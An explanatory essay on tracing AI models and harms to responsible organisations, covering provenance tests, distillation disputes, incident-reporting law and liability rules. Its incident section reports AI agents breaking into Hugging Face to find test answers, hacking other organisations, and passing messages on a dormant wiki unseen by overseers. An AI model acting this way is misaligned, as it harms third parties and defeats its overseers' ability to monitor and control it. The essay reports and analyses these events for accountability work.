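A dishonest company could also send just one request in ten to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, an earlier study of such substitution, takes an honest provider as the null hypothesis: the answers come from the advertised model. The difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings, which also changes the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this in three steps:

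1. Measure how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it.
2. Adjust for any shift that affects all the answers together, since a change of settings would cause one.
3. Count the answers that still look very unusual, and compare the total with what honest settings produce.

The test's false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% for 26 apparently honest services. In 13 of the 16 combinations tried, 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, gave it at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that used a substitute model for one answer in ten. It had practically no chance in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, running on its developer's own platform.

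A customer could afford to repeat such a test every week, but at a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an honest provider would then fail three or four times a year. The method also needs the weights of the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it to check a service that claims to run Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Evidence that only the developer has

A developer can prepare for a dispute over a model's origin by planting a fingerprint in the model before release. It trains the model to respond to a secret phrase with a particular reply, such as a ten-digit code. If a suspect model gives the same reply, the match is almost certainly not a coincidence. Fingerprinting need not make the model worse. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 55.05 on a set of standard tests before fingerprinting and 55.07 after.

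The developer has to be able to prove that it chose the secret phrase before the dispute began, for example by leaving a sealed copy with a third party. Using the phrase in public reveals it, so the developer would want to plant several.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to trace a model without planting anything beforehand. Models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier on. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage and checks whether it rises with the passage's position in the developer's training order. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model should show no such trend. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of that training run.

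The researchers tried this on 41 models that other people had made from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most 10^-8 for all but six. In the three cases with the weakest evidence, further training had also made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The order in which the original model was trained on its data is also useful evidence of who trained it. Somebody who steals or downloads a model gets the weights but not a record of that order. If the developer has kept the record private, being able to produce it is good evidence of having run the training. A developer that doesn't want to reveal all its data could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

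The same researchers also tried to identify a model from text alone, without being able to query it. One version of this test needed several hundred thousand tokens, so it would be useless for tracing a single scam email.

A signed release record is simpler. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from the model's weights and signs it with a private digital key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the record identifies only exact copies. The signature proves who vouched for the file, which is not necessarily who trained it. A weight comparison can link an altered model to its original, and the record can then link the original to a company.

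| Test | What the investigator needs | What the researchers tested | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | 210 pairs of models | All 69 related pairs | Set by the chosen p-value |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Both models' weights | 13 models, 8 possible parents | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Li and colleagues | Answers | 27 candidate models | 80.6% on the first guess | Not comparable |
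| LLMmap, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Answers | 6 services | 96% | 3% |
| *API-TAIL* | Answers and the advertised model's weights | 26 honest services, 16 combinations with a substitute | At least 69% in 13 of 16 | At most 6.9% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect's answers or probabilities, and the training order | 41 altered models | p of at most 10^-8 for 35 | Set by the chosen p-value |

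### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper argued that Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The group believed Huawei had "upcycled" it, which means copying parts of an ordinary model to make the experts of a larger one and then training the larger model further.

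The method measures the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in four tables in each layer, which belong to the part of the model that relates words to one another. This gives four curves running from the model's first layer to its last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in cases where a company had openly built one model from another, including an upcycled one.

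The accusers had other evidence from Huawei's published code, which contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, also notes that a former employee claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and had important innovations in its design. TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025) adds that Huawei defended the copyright notices as normal open-source practice, since it had credited the other people's code it used. Some commenters on Chinese forums argued that standard deviations were too crude to show that one model came from another. Alibaba had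 not commented by 7 July. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy was still available.

Huawei's answer about the copyright notice is reasonable, because reusing code is legal and common, and is little evidence of where the weights came from. The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Pairs of models within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so 0.927 is less exceptional than the usual range suggests. Yoon and colleagues compared only 12 models and didn't establish how often unrelated ones would score above 0.9. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, which makes the curves smooth, and smooth curves correlate easily. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating p-values, which compare the actual match with what chance would produce for the same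 two models.

The evidence justified asking Huawei for proof but did not establish copying. Huawei could have published early versions of the model, which would look random if the model had been trained from scratch. Alibaba could have checked Pangu's public weights against Qwen's training order without Huawei's help, although the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei reported using might have weakened the result. Neither company is known to have done so. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to rerun the calculations during the dispute.

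Building on Qwen would not have been wrong in itself, because Alibaba's licence for that model allowed it. Nvidia openly builds on Qwen. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, examined 46 of Nvidia's Nemotron models, 27 of which used Qwen weights according to their documentation. Anyone who counted those 27 as purely American would be wrong about who did much of the training.

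The study also shows that similar behaviour can be misleading evidence of a model's origin. The researchers took each Nemotron model's 100 closest neighbours by behaviour and counted the Qwen models among them. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, but 28.1% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen weights and 20.4% of the neighbours of those built on Nvidia's own weights. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may explain why the last figure is also above 14.9%. A model trained on another model's answers can behave like it without sharing its weights.

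### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when they distil a competitor's model without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek earlier that month in a memo to a US congressional committee.

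| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it was after | How Anthropic says it identified the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data and infrastructure; timing fitted its product plans |

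None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

Anthropic's evidence came from its account records, not from tests on the three companies' models. Those records were probably the only way to make the case. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because its training starts from its own random weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that no test based on weights can detect distillation. Answers that resemble Claude's are also weak evidence, because text written by Claude is all over the internet and any developer may have collected some by accident.

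Account records can be strong evidence of who was querying a model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. But the developers reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Separating the two takes judgement, and Anthropic didn't publish the records, so outsiders have to trust a competitor's claims. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back the same companies.

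The numbers don't show how much the accused developers gained. If the average exchange had 2,000 tokens, Moonshot would have collected 6.8 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion it used to train Kimi K2. That share is small, but a small amount of well-chosen data can make a big difference late in training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, so the case that it gained much from Claude is weaker than the case against MiniMax.

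Even if the accusation is true, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax still developed their own models. Distillation affects how much credit they deserve and whether they broke a contract, but it doesn't make Anthropic responsible for what their models do.

### Models tested under false names

Developers sometimes hide a model's origin before release by putting it on a public site under an invented name, so that people judge it without knowing who made it. In spring 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, came across strong models with names like "gpt2-chatbot". OpenAI later confirmed that it had been testing GPT-4o there. In April 2025 it offered early versions of GPT-4.1 as "Quasar Alpha" and "Optimus Alpha" through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

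Developers sometimes test unreleased models anonymously on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. They do this because a famous name can influence the voters, and because they can learn about problems before their reputation depends on the result. A developer can also use the tests to choose the version that voters like best. Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4.

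When a company releases a model under a false name, people guess who trained it, sometimes wrongly. In March 2026, many developers thought "Hunter Alpha", a model on OpenRouter, was DeepSeek's next release, until Xiaomi said it was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro.

The identification methods work poorly on unreleased models because nobody outside the company has a reference copy. A method that always picks the closest candidate will pick an older model, possibly from the wrong developer. Li and colleagues' method can also report that no candidate fits, which is more useful. If an unreleased model caused harm, the quickest way to find its developer would be to ask the site that hosted it, since the site had to get access from somebody. Users can also save the model's answers and compare them with those of new models as they come out.

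## From a harmful incident to a responsible organisation

In July 2026 Hugging Face found that AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend. An AI agent is a model that carries out long series of actions on its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, listed the model behind the agents as unknown. It might have been a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model with no safeguards. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

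Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

### How the two companies made the match

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own servers, and within hours they had a timeline and a list of the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the agents had touched. They still knew almost nothing about who was running the agents. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, at first suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, according to The Next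 Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. He was right, but the attack's sophistication was not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence and did not realise it. In its later technical report, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted its staff to odd activity in their research systems. They linked this to the hacking test but not to Hugging Face. The next day they went through files from a storage account at another company, which the agents had been using, and found Hugging Face credentials there. They contacted Hugging Face again, and this time the two companies compared notes:

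- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.
- The name of an OpenAI computer system appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same storage account appeared in both investigations.

The credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated attackers can get hold of the same password. Together with the computer name and the storage account, they made coincidence unlikely.

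The companies traced the attack by matching accounts and computers, without needing any of the tests that link a model to its maker. This took about a day once they were looking at the same evidence. Hugging Face had helped a lot by publishing its disclosure before it knew who was responsible, because OpenAI then knew of an unexplained attack that its own findings might fit. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model on rented servers, there would have been nobody to contact.

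OpenAI also confirmed the result against its own interest, which makes this attribution much more secure than most. Russia still denies NotPetya.

### "From a corporate blog"

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web about how the EU had found out: "We learned of it from a corporate blog." OpenAI did report the hack to the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Unless that report came after the blog post, Benifei's complaint applies more to lawmakers and the public than to the regulator.

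Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* made a related criticism, that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Since then, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research have examined the agents' behaviour independently, though they needed OpenAI's cooperation.

Anthropic worked in the other direction, from its own records to the victims. Days after OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed more than 141,000 of them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models Gone Rogue*, and found that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

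Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Gemini had got into three companies. In all these cases the developer itself was running the model, so its own records could establish who was responsible.

Those records are useful only if someone checks them. OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, in roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this activity. Other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation that they had tried to exploit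 a security flaw.

### Reporting duties and their deadlines

A victim's report can describe the damage, and a developer's report can name the model. An authority that received both could make the kind of match that OpenAI and Hugging Face made by contacting each other, including for companies that have never heard of one another. Several laws already require one or the other:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Main limit |
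|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU and UK) | The organisation that held the data | 72 hours after becoming aware | Only personal data |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law | Organisations in covered sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report within a month | Only significant incidents |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The model's provider | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | May not cover unreleased models |
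| California's SB 53 | The developer | 15 days | Narrow definition of an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | 72 hours | The same narrow definition |

Victims' duties are much the same as they were before AI agents. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) points out that the GDPR covers accidental breaches too, so it applies whether or not a human was behind the attack. The victim can also report before it has finished investigating and add the remaining details later.

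The duties on developers are newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI. The EU act requires reports "without undue delay", and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets the deadlines in days. The five-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so it had until 25 July. A developer that never notices has no deadline, which is how two months of posts on a German wiki could go unreported.

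It is also unclear whether the EU reporting duty applied. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI says that a research model it never meant to release did most of the hacking. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

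GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale in Europe, was also involved, which probably makes the case for reporting easier. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He has a point, because a developer with five days to report needs to know in advance whether it has to.

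OpenAI seems to have reported some incidents and not others. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had filed no report on either RubyGems or the German wiki. But according to The Next Web, a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report on the wiki. That confirmation is the better evidence, although the spokesperson would not say when the report arrived.

The American state laws leave an even larger gap. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has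 materially increased. The Hugging Face agents arguably met the first two conditions, but a material increase in catastrophic risk is much harder to show when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether its model was deceptive until somebody has investigated, but the report is supposed to start the investigation. They want developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed security, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A developer could send a short notice first and the details once it has the problem under control.

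That would help with attribution too, since a short notice with the date, model name and affected systems is enough for a match. It would produce many more reports, but the AI Office unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people in July.

Companies may worry that a report will be used against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A report can still lead to questions. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

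### Logs kept by hosts

A report can only pass on what somebody recorded, and in most cases several companies hold the records, each covering one step. The victim has the time of the attack and the network address it came from. The cloud company that owns the address knows which customer was renting the server. That customer may know which model it was running, and if the model was closed, its developer knows which account sent the requests. An investigator has to go through them in order, and the search can end if one company keeps no logs or deletes them after a month.

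The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028. Six months would have been more than enough for Hugging Face, but it would be too short for someone who learns after a year that an AI system wrongly rejected her loan application.

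In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission suggested that if a company fails to keep a required log, or won't let the victim see it, the court should presume that the log would have supported the victim unless the company proves otherwise. This would give companies a reason to keep good logs. At present a company with poor records may be better off in court, because the victim lacks the evidence to prove their case.

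Logging more of what people ask a chatbot puts their privacy at risk, because a thief could copy very private conversations from thousands of people. For attribution, a host usually needs only the account, the time, the model version and a hash of the text. It could then check later whether a given output came from its system without storing the conversation, as long as nobody has changed the text.

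### Identifiers for AI agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes another way to trace agents, which is to give each instance of a system, such as one chat session, an identifier similar to a number plate. Before dealing with an instance, others could look up the information attached to its identifier, which might include who developed the system and what incidents it has been involved in.

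Websites can already trace some AI agents to the companies that operate them. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the company digitally signs its agent's requests so that websites can check who sent them. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. If such an agent places 500 fake orders with an online shop, the owner can tell which company to contact.

An agent that has escaped or is run by a criminal will not sign anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so anyone relying on the account names would have blamed the wrong users. Websites could refuse all unsigned visitors, but they would lose most of their human visitors.

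A signature also doesn't identify the developer of the model inside the agent. The vendor in the forged-invoice example could sign every request its assistant makes while switching models each week. The identifier would be useful in an investigation only if it led to a dated record of the model version. And if a hundred agents share one identifier, it won't show which of them did the damage.

Identifiers are still useful because they quickly rule out agents whose operators have nothing to hide, which would leave investigators with fewer agents to check.

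### What a name does not prove

OpenAI's announcement showed who developed the agents. To win an ordinary negligence claim, a victim would also have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI was careless, and that the carelessness caused the loss.

Causation is fairly easy to establish here because both companies have records of what the agents did. Whether OpenAI was careless is in dispute. A lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knew before the attack that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack, though it concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is a newer question whether a company testing a model owes a duty to strangers whose systems the model might reach, but HSF Kramer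 expects courts to answer it with familiar principles.

Criminal law fits less well. An offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires someone who intended to get into a computer and knew that the access was unauthorised. If an AI agent chose its own target, it is hard to say who that person would be. An employer can be liable when an employee breaks the law at work, even if the employer knew nothing about it, but no court has decided whether the same applies to an AI agent.

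Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relies on this rule in the lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 29 September. The nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. Even if OpenAI can't blame its agents, the nonprofit still has to prove what OpenAI itself knew. Defendants can also still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

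OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. When California also sued in November, the company said it appeared to be singled out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). That complaint is understandable given what Anthropic, Meta and Google have acknowledged, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI was careless.

### Developer, modifier, deployer and user

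In the Hugging Face case one company trained the model, deployed it and gave it its task. Usually these are different organisations, and each of them controls something the others don't:

| Role | What it controls | What might count as careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety tests, release | Releasing a model with a known flaw and no warning |
| Modifier | Later changes to the weights | Removing safeguards, or not repeating the safety tests |
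| Deployer | The model's tools, permissions and monitoring | Letting it make payments that nobody approves |
| User | The task, and how far to rely on the result | Ignoring warnings |

Suppose the accounting firm lost $200,000 when its AI assistant paid forged invoices. An unknown person had altered the open-weight model the assistant ran on, removing its resistance to trickery. The vendor had let the assistant pay bills without approval, the firm had ignored two warnings from its bank, and the developer had published thin documentation. A court assigns 50% of the blame to the person who altered the model, 30% to the vendor, 15% to the firm and 5% to the developer.

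Nobody can find the modifier. What the firm recovers then depends on who bears the missing 50%:

| Rule for the missing share | Vendor and developer pay | The firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $70,000 | $130,000 |
| The missing share is split among the rest in proportion to blame | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Any defendant can be made to pay for all the others | $170,000 | $30,000 |

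American states use versions of all three. Under the first, a victim who fails to identify the modifier loses $100,000. Under the third, the vendor bears that loss, which gives it a good reason to find out where its models come from. However, the vendor's contract may well limit what it owes, and many American courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Regulators draw the line between developer and modifier differently. Under the EU's guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so the person who stripped out the safeguards in the example would not become one. If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. These rules only determine who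 has to document and test a model under the AI Act, so a court can still find a modifier careless even if the fine-tuning took only an hour.

Under the EU's new product liability directive, anyone who "substantially modifies" a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer. The directive applies to products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It doesn't use a compute threshold, and the harm a change can do is a much better guide to blame than the amount of computing it took.

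The directive also helps people who can't find the maker. A victim can ask a distributor to identify the manufacturer or the distributor's own supplier. If the distributor doesn't answer within a month and no responsible company in the EU can be found, the distributor becomes liable. Such a rule would have given the pharmacies that sold DES a strong reason to keep their records. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so the accounting firm could not use it. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

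American courts are beginning to consider whether a developer's suppliers can also be liable for harm. After a 14-year-old user of Character.AI killed himself, his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed against both, including on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. The parties settled in early 2026, so no jury decided how to divide responsibility between the two companies.

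### The school in Minab

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Maven helped it hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

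Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Claude's developer is publicly known, but that does little to establish who was responsible for the harm. Claude might have suggested the school as a target after reading old intelligence that described it as a military building. It might have summarised a file and left out a warning. Or staff might have picked the target without using Claude. Even in the first case, much of the blame could lie with whoever supplied the old intelligence, or with an officer who had only seconds to approve the suggestion and could not check it.

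To decide between these, an investigator would need to know when the building went on the target list and who put it there, what the model received and produced, and what the person who approved the strike saw. They would also need to determine whether the military would have bombed the school without the model, which is harder. Any records that could answer these questions are with the military and perhaps Palantir, so Anthropic can't provide them.

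The families would have trouble suing even with perfect records. American law bars claims against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime, and courts have sometimes extended that protection to contractors. An outsider can at most press for the findings. If the officials quoted in the press are right, most of the responsibility lies with the organisation that used the system, whichever model it contained.

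### Could developers pay by market share?

Sometimes nobody will be able to tell which model was involved. Suppose a criminal uses an AI voice to impersonate a woman's son and talks her out of $100,000. The criminal has vanished, no recording of the voice remains, and any of three developers' models could have produced it. Dividing the loss among the developers by market share, as some courts did with the drug DES, would ignore how much more readily some models help with fraud than others.

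A court could adjust for that by multiplying each developer's share of use by the rate at which its model helps with fraud:

Developer's share = (its use × its risk) ÷ (the same product, added up for all developers)

Here X and Y have good safeguards, and Z's are ten times worse:

| Developer | Share of use | Frauds per million requests | Pays by market share | Pays by share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
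| X | 50% | 1 | $50,000 | $17,900 |
| Y | 30% | 1 | $30,000 | $10,700 |
| Z | 20% | 10 | $20,000 | $71,400 |

If developers paid according to market share, X would pay nearly three times as much as it should and Z would pay too little, so a developer would gain nothing by improving its safeguards. Dividing the payment by share of risk instead gives Z a strong reason to improve them.

The same method can use evidence about the particular case. Suppose a recording survives, and a provenance test finds that its sound is four times as likely if X's model made it as if Y's or Z's did. Multiplying X's figure by four and rescaling all three to total 100% gives X and Z 46.5% each and Y 7%. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, which a group of scholars published in 2005, similarly count each activity that could have caused the damage as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it did.

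The main difficulty is getting the numbers. Developers of closed models know how many requests they handle, but nobody counts the uses of a downloaded open-weight model. The fraud rate is even harder to measure. A tester can measure how often a model agrees to help with a sample of fraudulent requests, but criminals try several models and settle on the one that works, so a model that is slightly more helpful than the rest could attract nearly all of them.

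Rostron's proposal to divide untraced gun cases in the same proportions as traced ones also goes wrong here. If investigators trace 60 frauds out of 100, 50 of them might lead to closed models, because closed models leave account records. Dividing the other 40 in the same proportions would hold the closed developers responsible for about 33 of them. If most of the 40 really came from open-weight models, as one would expect of untraceable cases, the closed developers would be held responsible for frauds they had nothing to do with because they kept good records.

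Records should count in a developer's favour instead. If X can show from its logs that its system did not produce the call, it should drop out of the case, as a drug company could in California. That would reward developers for keeping logs. Either Y and Z would then have to split the whole loss, or the woman would go without X's share. The California and New York judges argued about the same choice.

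Justice Richardson's objection of principle about DES also applies here, since Y would pay for a fraud that it very probably did not help with. The ordinary rule already produces a result in this example, because Z is more than 50% likely to be responsible. A court that accepted the figures could order Z to pay everything, in this case and in every other one like it, including the 29% that came from X and Y. Judges are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone, partly for this reason, and a proportional rule would be fairer to Z.

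Dividing liability by market share could make sense for companies that host the same open-weight model with the same settings. Their products are interchangeable, they know how many requests they handle, and a victim may not be able to tell which one served the criminal. Even then, a host that monitors its customers carefully should pay less than one that doesn't.

### Strict liability for developers or for users

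Strict liability would simplify the victim's case by removing the need to prove carelessness. Under this rule, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The same rule generally applies to people who use explosives. The victim still has to show which activity caused the harm, so strict liability does not help identify an unknown model.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for making developers strictly liable, so that they pay for all the harm their models cause, even if they weren't careless. A victim can rarely prove that a lab was careless when even the lab doesn't fully understand its model. A developer that pays only for carelessness will take the usual precautions and then build and run as many risky models as it likes. Strict liability would also make it consider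 whether each model is worth the risk. Weil would add punitive damages for accidents that nearly became catastrophes, because no company could pay for an actual catastrophe.

A 2020 European Parliament proposal, which never became law, would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable, with a limit of €2 million for death or injury. It defined operators as those who control the risk and benefit from the system. The operator decides what the AI may do and is usually the only party the victim can name.

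Whether the developer or the businesses using its model should pay for harm depends on who can prevent it more cheaply. Suppose a flaw in a model causes 1,000 accidents a year at $5,000 each, or $5 million in total. The developer could fix the flaw for $2 million, while the 10,000 businesses using the model would have to spend $1,000 each on checks, or $10 million in total, to catch the errors. Making the developer pay for the accidents leads to the cheaper fix. But suppose the accidents happen because businesses let the model make payments unsupervised. An approval step costing each business $50 would solve the problem for $500,000, and the developer probably couldn't solve it at all. Making the developer pay for those accidents would give the businesses less reason to add the step.

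Open-weight models are the hardest case for developer liability. Moonshot can't see who runs Kimi or take it back, so strict liability for everything anyone does with it would be close to a ban on releasing weights. Some people would welcome such a ban, but it would also take away the kind of model that Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack on its own systems.

When it is unclear who caused a harm, there is a good case for letting the victim collect from the deployer first, because she knows which bank or hospital she dealt with. If the model was at fault, the deployer can then claim the money back from its vendor, and the vendor from the developer. The deployer and vendor both need records to pass the cost on, so they have a reason to keep them. The international nuclear conventions work roughly this way. They make the operator of a power station liable for an accident even if a supplier's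 part failed, so victims don't have to work out whose part it was.

Unlike a nuclear operator, however, a small accounting firm has no licence or compulsory insurance for its AI assistant. Deployers would need insurance too, at least for systems that can move money or injure people. Victims still could not collect from an anonymous criminal who used a downloaded model. In European countries, funds financed by motor insurers already compensate people injured by drivers the police never find. A similar fund for AI would still have to settle how much each developer pays in, but it could use rough averages, and victims would not have to wait for an investigator to identify the model.

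## Sharing information about developers between countries

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack about a day after they began comparing evidence, because both wanted to find its source. Rival governments may not share that goal, and an agreement between them has to work even if one side is tempted to cheat.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other before letting a company train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each government would need to know which organisations on the other side could train such a model, which entity is legally responsible for each, where their chips are, and which large training runs they have finished or planned.

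The location of a developer's chips can be hard to establish because developers rent chips abroad. Oracle, for example, rents chips to ByteDance. If each country declared only the data centres on its own soil, nobody would add up ByteDance's total. If countries instead declared only the chips their own companies use, the host country would have no reason to look for chips rented to foreign developers. Asking both the host country and the developer's home country to report the same chips produces two lists to compare.

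### From a declaration to an inspection

A declaration system would have four steps:

1. Each government lists its developers, large data centres and large training runs.
2. The other governments compare the list with their own evidence.
3. They ask about anything that doesn't fit.
4. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, inspectors visit.

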